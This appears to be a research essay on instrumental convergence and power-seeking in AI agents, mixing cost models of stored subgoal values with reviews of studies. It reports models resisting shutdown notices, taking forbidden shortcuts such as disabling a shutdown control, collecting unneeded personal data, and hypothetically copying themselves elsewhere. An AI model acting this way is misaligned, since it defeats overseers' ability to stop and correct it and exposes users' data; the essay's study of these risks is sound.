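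The theorems also differ from the payoff equation in that they count the goals for which an action is best, whereas a stored value also depends on how much the agent gains or loses in each case. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of reward functions. The first action keeps three end states within reach and the second keeps only two of those three, so the first is a detour unless the third end state is the best. A bounded agent might still benefit from storing a preference for the first action if the detour is short, just as the robot benefits from updating its map every morning.

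### How much the thesis predicts

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) studies the same question without assuming that agents collect rewards step by step. In its model, an agent makes a series of choices, some with uncertain results, and ends with one of a fixed number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

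Tarsney then asks what an agent with random goals would choose. Its utility function is equally likely to favour any outcome over any other, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and it almost certainly cares about something. "Wider range" can mean several things, and they lead to different predictions:

| What option A offers compared with option B | Chance that the agent chooses A |
|---|---|
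| All of B's lotteries and some others | More than half |
| All of B's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | Practically certain |
| A copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and some others | At least half |
| The same relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | More than half |

The first two rows explain why the stored value of a convergent means so often has the right sign. If option A includes everything option B offers, choosing A can't make the agent worse off, whatever its goal. If A also allows an improvement in every direction, it is better for every goal, so the agent would give up at least a little to get it.

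Tarsney argues that continued operation roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Free information also fits, since the agent can ignore it. Resources such as money, energy and computing power may improve an agent's chances of achieving any goal, but Tarsney considers this case more tenuous because it requires more idealisation.

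In practice, most choices close off some possibilities and open others, so none of these comparisons may apply. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. In an example with ten outcomes, option A lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine equally likely.

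An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers A, because A lets it rule out the terrible one. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers B, because B gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome, compared with 11% under A. Which option agents are more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney concludes that convergence is real but may not predict much unless we know something about an agent's goals. He expects it to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control over what happens, since nearly any goal would benefit from that.

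This problem affects an outside observer more than the agent itself. The courier robot can average over its own five kinds of day, so it doesn't need a measure of power that works for every possible goal. The stored value then reflects what the robot has to do. An observer who knows only that the robot has some goal can't calculate that average.

### When the argument holds

A general stored value is most useful when an agent faces many different tasks. Suppose the robot that counts in whole parcels has 200 kinds of day instead of five, and each comes up five times in 1,000 mornings. A separate value for each kind of day would never be wrong, but its five uses would save only 490, and setting it up takes 500. Across all 200 kinds, the robot would lose 2,000. If a single value for a charged battery still loses 60 per use, it saves a net 38 on each of the 1,000 mornings, or 37,500 in total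 after set-up.

The other conditions matter as well. With the original five kinds of day, each of the following changes affects the net saving:

| Change | Planning saved per reuse | Stale loss per use | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 60 | 38 |
| The fifth kind of day comes up once in 20 days | 98 | 15 | 83 |
| Each charge makes two more parcels late | 98 | 100 | −2 |
| Planning takes 15 minutes instead of 30 | 48 | 60 | −12 |
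| Charging on the fifth kind of day loses 30 parcels instead of 3 | 98 | 600 | −502 |

A charged battery is worth at least 21 parcels on average in every row, and charging is the right choice on at least four days in five. Storing that value is worthwhile only if planning also takes a lot of computation, charging takes few resources, and the exceptions are rare or do little harm.

When an agent loses little by ignoring exceptions, it may have no reason to check for them. In the original example, where the fifth kind of day loses only 0.03 of a parcel, recognising that day in advance would save the robot 0.6 per use. If the check takes more computation than that, the robot does better to charge every morning without checking which kind of day it is. Bostrom describes a similar trade-off for final goals. An agent has a reason to delete part of a goal if that part takes a lot of resources to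 store or process and is unlikely ever to affect a decision.

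## Conditions under which these stored values stop paying

The courier robot can charge every morning without checking whether it needs to, because unnecessary charging is rare or loses little. The same condition can stop holding for resources, information and continued operation, usually because the situation changes one term of the payoff equation while the stored value stays the same.

### Resources beyond the point of use

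An agent gains less from each extra unit of a resource once it has enough. Suppose the robot can load spare batteries in the morning, and loading each one makes two parcels late, a loss of 200. The first spare saves 600 on average, the second 50 and the third nothing, so the robot should take one and gain 400. If it has stored 600 as the value of every spare, it takes all three and gains only 650 − 600 = 50. Using the stored value saves 98 in planning but raises the stale loss, qL, to 400 − 50 = 350.

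*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) found the same flattening in language-model agents working on 67 retail tasks. The agents completed 44 tasks with all seven available lookup tools and also 44 with only the tools each task needed, but they completed 14 when one needed tool was missing. The surplus tools did not increase the number of tasks completed, so an agent that had to spend resources to get them would have been worse off.

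### Safety that crowds out the task

Protecting a means can also take time from the task, which raises L. Suppose each busy road the robot crosses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying it. With 5,000 parcels still to deliver, the expected loss from crossing is 0.05 of a parcel, or 5, while a detour loses 50. A robot that has stored "avoid anything that might destroy me" takes the detour, for a net loss of 45 each time. With three crossings a morning, it loses 135 to save 98.

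Real training produces similar behaviour. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes a walking robot trained both to move at a commanded speed and to avoid falls. On the hardest ground, such as stepping stones, a controller trained from scratch tended to stop in front of obstacles. The designers added a bonus for moving forward at roughly the right speed, so that the robot could slow down for an obstacle but would lose the bonus if it stopped.

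### Information that can't change a decision

The robot loses 10 each time it updates its map, so one pointless update does little harm. But if the map server has failed and the robot retries after every empty update, by the tenth attempt it has lost 100, more than it saved by not planning.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave language-model agents questions to answer with a search tool that the researchers could break so that it returned unrelated paragraphs. The seven agents whose judgments they recorded called 97–100% of the broken tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at that point on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

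Some persistence is sensible, because a tool may recover or a reworded query may succeed. Still, an agent should become more likely to stop as useless results accumulate. In the smaller models, each additional useless result instead made stopping slightly less likely. Stating a stopping rule or a price per search in the instructions helped only partly. When the surrounding software enforced the rule by allowing only an answer after five useless results in a row, every model succeeded more often with a broken tool. The agents behaved as if searching had a fixed positive value that they never rechecked, although the study doesn't show that they store such a value.

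*CARE-PO* (2026) also counts searches as wasted when the agent confirms a fact again despite already knowing enough, or splits one precise request into several vague ones. Some agents repeat nearly the same request until they reach their limit and can't answer at all.

Unlike an ideal agent, real models can't always ignore information they don't need. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones.

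### The last steps of a task

Continued operation is worth less as a task nears its end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an agent that can wait in one state for no reward, or jump to another for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 on every later step. It should wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left does best to wait throughout, and earns nothing.

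In another of their tests, a car sits in a queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit in time. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the task. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is clearly better, because there are no later moves for a crash to prevent. A stored preference for caution would be wrong at that step, even if it had been right until then.

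Pardo and colleagues also trained agents to balance a pole for a fixed time. The agents that couldn't see the time remaining learned a constant value for keeping the pole upright, although the true value fell as time ran out.

This matters less in longer tasks. If the courier robot charges each evening for the next day, the charge on its last evening loses 200 and gains nothing. That loss averages less than 1 per use over 250 days and 67 per use over three days, though three uses couldn't make up for the 500 needed for set-up anyway.

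### Single-purpose agents

An agent with only one job may have almost no planning to save, which lowers c. Suppose a hospital robot carries samples around the same loop and docks after every tenth trip. It never has to decide whether to charge, so a stored value for a charged battery replaces no planning, and each lookup is a loss of 2. The designer can store the routine instead. Money or a map of the city would also be useless to this robot, even if they are useful to agents in general.

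### Stopping and handing over

Continued operation has negative value in some tasks. Shutting down the courier robot would mean 5,000 fewer deliveries only if nobody else made them. If a replacement can deliver just as many, staying on adds nothing, and if the robot's brakes are faulty, staying on does harm. A robot that has stored the value of staying on as 5,000 deliveries will still resist shutdown in either case.

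Language-model agents can also be slow to switch away from a failing tool. Zhang and colleagues gave some agents a working second search tool. When the first tool always failed, two models switched after the first useless result. Another model had switched by the fourth action on only 17% of questions, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the first tool worked.

A handover can also be a case the agent has never met. Suppose that on some mornings a van comes to the depot at eight to take over part of the courier robot's round. The robot follows its stored value, charges first and misses the van, so six parcels are late and it loses 600. If these mornings make up a share x of uses and there are no other harmful flips, the net saving per use is

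98 − 600x

This reaches zero when x is 98/600, or about 16%.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Average loss per use | Net saving per use | Storing pays from reuse number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 98 | 6 |
| 5% | 30 | 68 | 8 |
| 10% | 60 | 38 | 14 |
| 15% | 90 | 8 | 63 |
| 16% | 96 | 2 | 251 |
| 17% | 102 | −4 | never |
| 20% | 120 | −22 | never |

If the robot also loses 20 per use to ordinary harmful flips, the limit falls to 78/600, or 13%.

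A check for anything unusual raises the limit. Suppose the check uses 5, catches four out of five unfamiliar cases, and makes the robot plan afresh in those. The average loss in an unfamiliar case then falls from 600 to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200, and storing is worthwhile until such cases reach 93/200, or 46.5% of uses. Designing a check that recognises cases nobody has seen before is difficult. A trial in a district without vans would give an estimate of zero for the share of unfamiliar cases.

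### Whose losses count

So far, L has counted only late parcels, because they are all the robot's reward covers. Other people can lose by its decisions too. Suppose the stored value makes the robot charge unnecessarily on 5% of mornings, and on those mornings it keeps an electric ambulance waiting for the charger, a loss to the public of 2,000. The net saving then depends on whose losses we include:

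| Losses included | Stale loss per use | Net saving per use |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's late parcels | 5% × 400 = 20 | 78 |
| Late parcels and the ambulance's delay | 5% × 2,400 = 120 | −22 |

The ambulance's delay is a drawback of storing the value only on mornings when planning would have led the robot to do something else. If the robot also delays ambulances on mornings when it needs the charge, planning with the same reward would lead to the same delay, and the designer would have to change the reward to prevent it.

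A reward can omit the developer's losses as well as the public's. *SAAS* (2026) reports that language models search more than they need to when training rewards them only for the final answer. That reward doesn't penalize extra searches, even though they cost money.

Users can also bear the loss when an agent collects more of their data than a task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks, each with a defined minimum of personal data that was enough to complete it. All ten agents went beyond the minimum, in 7% to 52% of tasks depending on the agent. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request those two fields or the patient's entire record. Requesting the entire record may save the agent from working out what it needs, but it exposes the patient to a possible leak. The agents that completed more tasks also tended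 to collect more unnecessary data. The study doesn't establish why they collected it, and its newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may behave differently.

When agents share a resource, each may gain by taking more even though the group loses. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an earlier series of tests, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource.

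Better planning doesn't fix a reward that leaves out somebody's losses, and it may make the outcome worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that pursues an imperfect version of what its designer wants. An agent that knows nothing about the world is usually harmless, as when a humanoid robot with an untrained controller just falls over. An agent that knows the world well and pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's may change the world disastrously. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold set between the values those two agents produce.

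Under certain conditions, a highly capable agent provably falls below the threshold unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and still produces useful results. Fresh planning can therefore be worse for the designer than a crude stored value, because the agent pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

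### When the agent pursues the stored value as an end

An agent that pursues a stored value as an end may seek out situations where the value is inaccurate, which it would have no reason to do if it used the value only as an estimate.

Suppose 90% of the courier robot's parcel lists are long and 10% are short, and its stored battery value misleads it on 2% of mornings with a long list and 58% of mornings with a short one. The overall rate at which the value misleads the robot, q, is then 7.6%, and the value saves about 68 per use. If a designer then rewards the robot for having a full battery and lets it choose its rounds, it always chooses short ones because they use less power. This raises q to 58%, and the robot loses 134 per use, measured in parcels. An engineer who had measured q before the reward changed would have expected a gain.

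Designers of walking robots often face a similar problem with the survival bonus, a constant reward for every moment the robot stays upright. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker. With no bonus, the walker had trouble discovering how to walk and tended to fall forward, while a bonus of 5 tended to make it stand still. A bonus of 1 worked best, so rewarding a means to a goal can help an agent learn if the reward is small enough.

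*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) notes that a simulated humanoid could earn a reward of almost 5,000 from its survival bonus by standing still for 1,000 steps. The search found policies that did this, so the researchers removed the bonus during training. *HuMBLE* (2026) still includes the bonus among several rewards for a humanoid robot.

### How slight conflation keeps an agent at the means

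In Marklund and colleagues' three-state loop, the stepping stone's true reward is −1, but an agent that takes it to be 1 stays there and never collects the large reward at the goal. They show that mixing even a little of each state's value into its reward can cause this mistake.

Let r be the true reward for each state and V its value, meaning how much more reward than average the agent can expect in total if it starts there and acts well. The reward the agent actually pursues is r̂. It conflates reward and value to a degree β, between 0 and 1, if

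c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

for some constants c and k, with c above 0. The constants only rescale and shift the reward, which doesn't change the agent's preferences. With β close to 0, the agent pursues nearly the true reward. With β at 1, it treats value as if it were reward.

In the earlier example, the reward at the goal is 20 and leaving the common state takes an average of 100 steps. If we set the value of the common state to 0, formulas in Marklund and colleagues' appendix give the stepping stone a value of 18.6 and the goal a value of 19.8. The stepping stone is worth nearly as much because the goal is only one step away.

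With β at 10%, the stepping stone's reward becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96. That is still far more than the 0.21 per step the agent appears to earn by going round the loop, so the agent stays on the stepping stone.

The degree of conflation needed for this depends on how often the agent can reach the goal and how large the reward there is:

| Average steps to leave the common state | Reward at the goal | The agent stays if conflation exceeds |
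|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 63% |
| 10 | 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 20 | 6% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1% |

A larger reward at the goal makes the problem worse because it also raises the value of the stepping stone. The agent can collect a share of that value at every step, but the goal's reward only once every 102 steps. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, traps the agent if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

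They identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

A charging dock can meet the second condition because the robot can stay there all day. It meets the first if the robot can deliver only a few parcels a day and each earns a large reward. Both conditions also hold in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. Finishing the level ends the game, but the player can stay on the ladder indefinitely. An agent trained on a reward learned from people's choices stayed at the top of the ladder.

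Conflation could even make an agent avoid shutdown when people want it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown would then be valuable, so the agent would receive a conflated reward for taking them. It could get more reward by taking such steps forever than by shutting down.

The theorem covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar results in more complex environments but haven't proved them. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real systems, where the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The shutdown example is hypothetical, and the failure in the ladder example is harmless.

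Designers can also avoid this problem by using a 1999 method, cited by Marklund and colleagues, that rewards progress without changing which behaviour is best. The courier robot could, for instance, gain 6 whenever its battery rises above half and lose 6 whenever it falls below half, so it would earn nothing by sitting on the dock.

### Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems

Even when an agent benefits from storing a value for power, it may not seek much of it. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the payoff equation, his L includes other people's losses. He argues that fears of catastrophe are justified only if many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that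 power is useful or that many agents would seek some.

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorem by Turner and colleagues that keeping options open is best under most arrangements of rewards. One is that the theorem mainly supports a claim about avoiding shutdown. An agent might keep its options open to help people, and needn't harm anyone to do so. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to preserve those desires and leave less to chance. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

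Tarsney's point about agents that could gain almost complete control is a partial reply. Such an agent might accept large risks if it would otherwise have little influence, but it has less reason to seek control if doing so has serious drawbacks or it already expects a good result. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us. But he thinks the argument may have little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much control.

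Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If agents would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, we can't predict from the number of states whether they would avoid shutdown either.

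The payoff equation avoids this problem because it doesn't count states. Counting sheep in Dreamland doesn't deliver parcels, so the courier robot would value Dreamland no more than shutdown. But this doesn't help an observer who doesn't know the robot's tasks.

Thorstad also objects that we can't learn much about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Someone with those two values swapped would be a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Similarly, designers don't choose an AI system's goals by shuffling rewards at random. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad complains that such theorems assume almost nothing about designers and describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

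Marklund and colleagues' work on conflation partly answers this by describing how training could push rewards towards means without random shuffling. Thorstad doubts that such errors would become extreme in capable systems. He discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with many keys, collected them and ignored the chests. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, it explained why hoarding keys would be a mistake. It also refused to infect people with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer.

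But a system that recognises a mistake may still make it. The search agents that Zhang and colleagues tested called the results useless and kept searching. Pointless searches are very different from disempowering humanity, so this is weak evidence about extreme cases. Thorstad accepts that one could argue that advanced systems will understand moral reasons without acting on them, but says supporters of the theorems still have to make that argument. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a system's knowledge of what people want will control what it does.

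## Whether training makes AI systems follow this calculation

The payoff equation shows when an agent would gain by storing a subgoal's value, but a neural network doesn't choose what to store by calculating that gain. Training adjusts the network's weights to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The network will therefore learn to store values for the reason the equation describes only if planning lowers its reward in training, or if it lacks the capacity to plan.

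### When training makes planning scarce

Suppose engineers train the courier robot in a simulator whose clock stops whenever the robot plans or looks something up. Thinking then delays no parcels, so c and h are both zero, but the stored value still misleads the robot on 5% of mornings. Each reuse therefore loses 20, so training should favour planning every time. If the clock runs normally, each reuse gains 78, as before. If the clock counts only a fraction f of the robot's thinking time, each reuse is worth 98f − 20, so storing the value can be worthwhile only if f is more than about a fifth.

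Developers can discourage computation by lowering the reward for long reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a language model that works with sound and writes out its reasoning before it answers. When training penalized overthinking, the model's accuracy peaked at 77.1% with about 35–40 tokens of reasoning. Without the penalty, it needed much longer reasoning to reach its peak of 76.5%. The result doesn't show why shorter reasoning was enough. The model may have learned to reuse stored conclusions, or the extra reasoning may never have helped.

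A time limit has a similar effect. *What goals will AIs have?*, an essay on how training might shape a future AI system, points out that a system has less time for its work if it stops to reflect on whether that work serves humanity. The essay predicts that training will push such a system towards whatever answer lets it keep working.

Not every model seems to face a heavy penalty for extra computation. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that reasoning models use extra computation even on trivial questions. If thinking longer barely reduces a model's reward, the model gains little by looking up a subgoal's stored value instead of recomputing it.

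A limit on computation per step could also force a network to store values. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't plan for longer on a harder problem unless it writes out its reasoning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a plan a model has before it starts writing. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved one step at a time through a grid with walls, and a separate decoder predicted its coming moves from its internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time and all of the next five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would score 25% and 0.1%. The model had some information about its route but apparently not much of a long plan, although a better decoder might find more.

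A network that has to answer immediately can use a subgoal's stored value as the substitute it needs for the rest of the plan. This constraint is looser when the network can write out its reasoning first. It may also matter little for short chains of reasoning, since Carlsmith roughly estimated that the step from ends to means takes about 0.1% of a network's computation.

If training doesn't penalise computation and the fixed limit doesn't constrain the network, the equation gives no reason to expect the network to store values, but it may store them anyway. *What goals will AIs have?* describes a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network walked past it to the corner. In every training maze, heading for the corner had worked as well as looking for cheese, so both had earned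 the same reward.

### Turner's argument from reward

Alex Turner, who posts as turntrout and was the first author of the paper on POWER, argued in 2024 that training could produce a taste for power in the same way. The argument has six steps:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own.
2. This process will strengthen behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will spread to new situations.
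3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI system will complete those tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reward it for gaining power again and again.
6. The parts of the network that training strengthens will probably favour gaining power for the system's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

Turner's shorter version on the Alignment Forum weakens "probably" in the last step to "a decent chance".

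These steps require power to be useful in many tasks, much as the payoff equation depends on recurrence, but the tendency could form even if planning took no computation and storing the value saved none. In Turner's mild example, an AI system regularly reserves slightly more computing power than it needs "just in case". In the severe one, it runs a copy of itself elsewhere and explains that this protects the user's interests.

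The sixth step is the hardest to establish. Turner acknowledges that a system that wants power for its own sake and one that wants it briefly to finish a task both take power-seeking actions, so rewarding those actions could strengthen either motive. Suppose the courier robot has 20 parcels to deliver every morning in training. The rules "charge first" and "charge first if the list is long" then earn the same reward. If on some mornings it has only five parcels, all nearby, charging first makes two of them late, and training discourages charging first on those mornings. The tendency Turner describes should therefore be strongest when training rarely includes tasks where power is useless or gaining it does harm.

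The writer Gwern replied that this adds nothing to ordinary instrumental reasoning. An agent that faces unpredictable tasks should keep some savings and spare computing power even if it can't say what they are for, just as people buy insurance. Turner had predicted that AI agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in new situations they would seek power without any larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions already seemed true and were what one would expect from any flexible agent.

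Gwern also argued that every agent has to stop reasoning at some level and act. A muscle contracts on a signal, without reasoning, but the movement still serves a purpose. Parts of a network that simply seek power could serve an instrumental drive in the same way. According to another commenter, Turner replied that these parts need not serve any broader plan, because the agent as a whole would seek power without one.

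Only cases where insurance is clearly worthless can tell the two views apart. Suppose loading a spare battery loses the robot 200 but saves it 1,000 on days when it would otherwise run flat. The spare is then worth loading if the chance of running flat is above 20%. If a van full of charged batteries follows the robot all day, the spare is worth nothing. An agent that reasons as Gwern describes will leave the spare behind once it has worked this out, while an agent that wants batteries for their own sake will still load it. Turner's "just in case" purchases can't settle the question, because the agent making them is uncertain about what it will need.

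### Strategies that harden into values

Richard Ngo's comparison of goals with genes suggests another way that strategies could become fixed values, which is that other strategies come to depend on them. Evolution could in principle replace an old gene that many others depend on, but finding a replacement that didn't break them would take too much searching.

This account depends on the computation needed to change a value. Suppose the robot's battery value is out of date and loses it 20 points per use, while a round of planning uses 100 points. If one round is enough to correct the value, the robot recovers those points after five uses. But suppose 30 other stored values are based on the robot starting with a full battery, and each needs its own round of planning. Correcting them all then uses 3,100 points, which take 155 uses to recover. A robot with only 100 uses left would lose less by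 keeping the battery value, even if it knows the value is wrong.

One commenter argued that if an agent could do the same work directly, adding a new goal can only hurt its existing ones, and asked why larger plans should need new goals. Ngo answered that goals are like employees, because a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. Another commenter accepted that organisations drift in this way, but argued that if the founders could press a button to prevent it, they should. On that view, a more capable agent would have less hardening, because it would be better at keeping its means in line with its ends. A third doubted that terminal goals are the stable ones, arguing that competition pushes many instrumental goals towards a convergent set and leaves terminal goals freer to vary.

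*What goals will AIs have?* also considers whether an AI system could come to want convergent means, such as knowledge or resources, for their own sake. One objection it raises is that these are only a few specific things among the many that might correlate with reward in training. Three contributors gave chances of 50%, 50% and 80% that such goals or other proxies for reward would feature prominently in their imagined system. Because these figures cover both kinds of goal, the chance for convergent means alone could be much lower.

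*Technical Report* (2025), a study of how language-model agents drift from their assigned goals, found something like hardening within a single run. The longer an agent's instrumental phase lasted, the further its stated goal drifted from the assigned one. When nothing else pushed the agents to drift, those that did nearly always described a mixture of the assigned and instrumental goals rather than a complete switch. The drift came from text in the agents' context, so it doesn't show that training would cause a similar change in a model's weights.

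### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models solved mathematics problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a notice that the next use of the command would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to continue 88–95% of the time. Instructions to allow a shutdown reduced that to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

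Staying on was useful in this test, because the models couldn't finish the problems otherwise. A model that worked everything out afresh might resist too. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used a similar set-up to find out what drove the resistance, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice in the middle of the task | 7% |
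| Same, with advance instructions to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with instructions that shutdown comes before everything else and how to comply | 100% |
| Same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown notice after the task is finished | 100% |

In the first four conditions, compliance meant using the command straight away, so even a brief look around counted as a failure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

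In the last condition, staying on no longer helped with the task, and none of the models resisted. Gemini did not resist in any of its 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance there is probably below 0.3%. The researchers conclude that the models had been trying to finish their work under unclear instructions. Gemini also considered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs where it failed to comply. It failed less often after an advance instruction, but considered this possibility in 89% of those failures.

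However, all the models had been told to shut down, and that instruction could have overridden a mild preference for staying on. Google DeepMind accepts this possibility. A more sensitive test would give the model no instruction about shutting down and let it choose whether to stay on.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that the danger is much the same if a model works out anew in each session that staying switched on is useful. The reply was that people can limit what a model does through its instructions if it takes its goals from them, but would have less control over a goal the model carried from one session to the next.

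### Shortcuts and keys that serve no purpose

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget credits or disabling a control that would shut down a machine. The researchers varied whether the rules allowed the shortcut and whether it helped. Each condition had 210 runs:

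| The shortcut | Runs in which a model took it |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | 4 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, with the official procedure blocked | 37 |

Permission is the same in the two middle rows, so unclear rules can't easily explain the difference between them. Models almost never took a shortcut that didn't help, as one would expect if they were responding to its usefulness. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, but vague rules added about ten cases to the four in the first row.

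These results are modest evidence against a general habit of grabbing resources or avoiding shutdown. The shortcuts were rare even when they were useful, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases across all eight conditions. The study also didn't first train the models to rely on these shortcuts, so it can't show whether a model keeps using a means that used to work.

Arghal and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b sometimes picked up a key it didn't need. In one version of their grid, the model needed the key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it picked up the key every time. In another version there was no door, but it still picked up the key in 17% of 100 runs. In that version, three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time.

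The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training on text about keys could produce this behaviour without any reward for collecting them. The researchers didn't test whether more thinking would have stopped the behaviour.

Reward in training has a less regular effect than Turner's argument might suggest. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 questions to 16 successive versions of the model OLMo-3-7B-Think. The questions covered behaviour such as evading shutdown and copying itself, and another model judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning. The share of answers that did was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, 38% after preference training, 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and 12% at the end.

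But the reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. Few such tasks require a model to gain power, so Turner's third step may not have applied. The scores also measure what the model wrote rather than what it did. Two judges agreed on only 55% of answers at the peak, but on 88% at the end.

### A test modelled on outcome devaluation

None of these studies first trained a model to rely on a means and then made that means useless. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a machine version of the outcome devaluation experiments in which rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. With a limit on thinking time, this experiment would test the payoff equation.

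Engineers would train a model on many tasks where collecting blue discs helps, because the discs open doors or can be exchanged for tools. They would reward it only for finishing tasks, never for collecting discs. An invented object is better than a key because the model has read nothing about the invented object. A control copy would get the same training, except that collecting discs would not help it finish tasks.

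The engineers would then stop training and give both copies tasks where discs are plainly useless and collecting one takes extra steps. Like the rats, the models would get no feedback, so they couldn't learn during the test that discs had lost their value. Some runs would allow no written reasoning, some a little and some a lot. The possible explanations predict different results:

| What the model learned in training | With no time to think | With plenty of time |
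|---|---|---|
| To plan afresh each time | Collects about as often as the control copy | Rarely collects |
| A stored value that planning can correct | Often collects | Rarely collects |
| To want discs for their own sake | Often collects | Often collects |

A model that has stored the value should therefore persist less when it has more time to think. To test whether the model stored the value because doing so saved computation, the engineers could train some copies with a penalty for long reasoning and others without it. The payoff equation predicts more persistence in the copies trained with the penalty, while Turner's argument predicts persistence in both groups, as long as discs were useful often enough.

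More reasoning doesn't always improve planning, however. Gema and colleagues added irrelevant mathematics to simple questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every answer right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. Long reasoning might similarly lead a model in the disc test to wrongly conclude that it should collect discs. The engineers should therefore also ask it whether a disc would help, and check that its answers improve with more time.

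The same study found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, while most other models stayed about the same. If the desire came from a stored value that reasoning could correct, we would expect longer reasoning to weaken it. But the model was answering questions about its attitudes, and nothing in those questions made survival useless, so it might have just thought of more reasons to survive.

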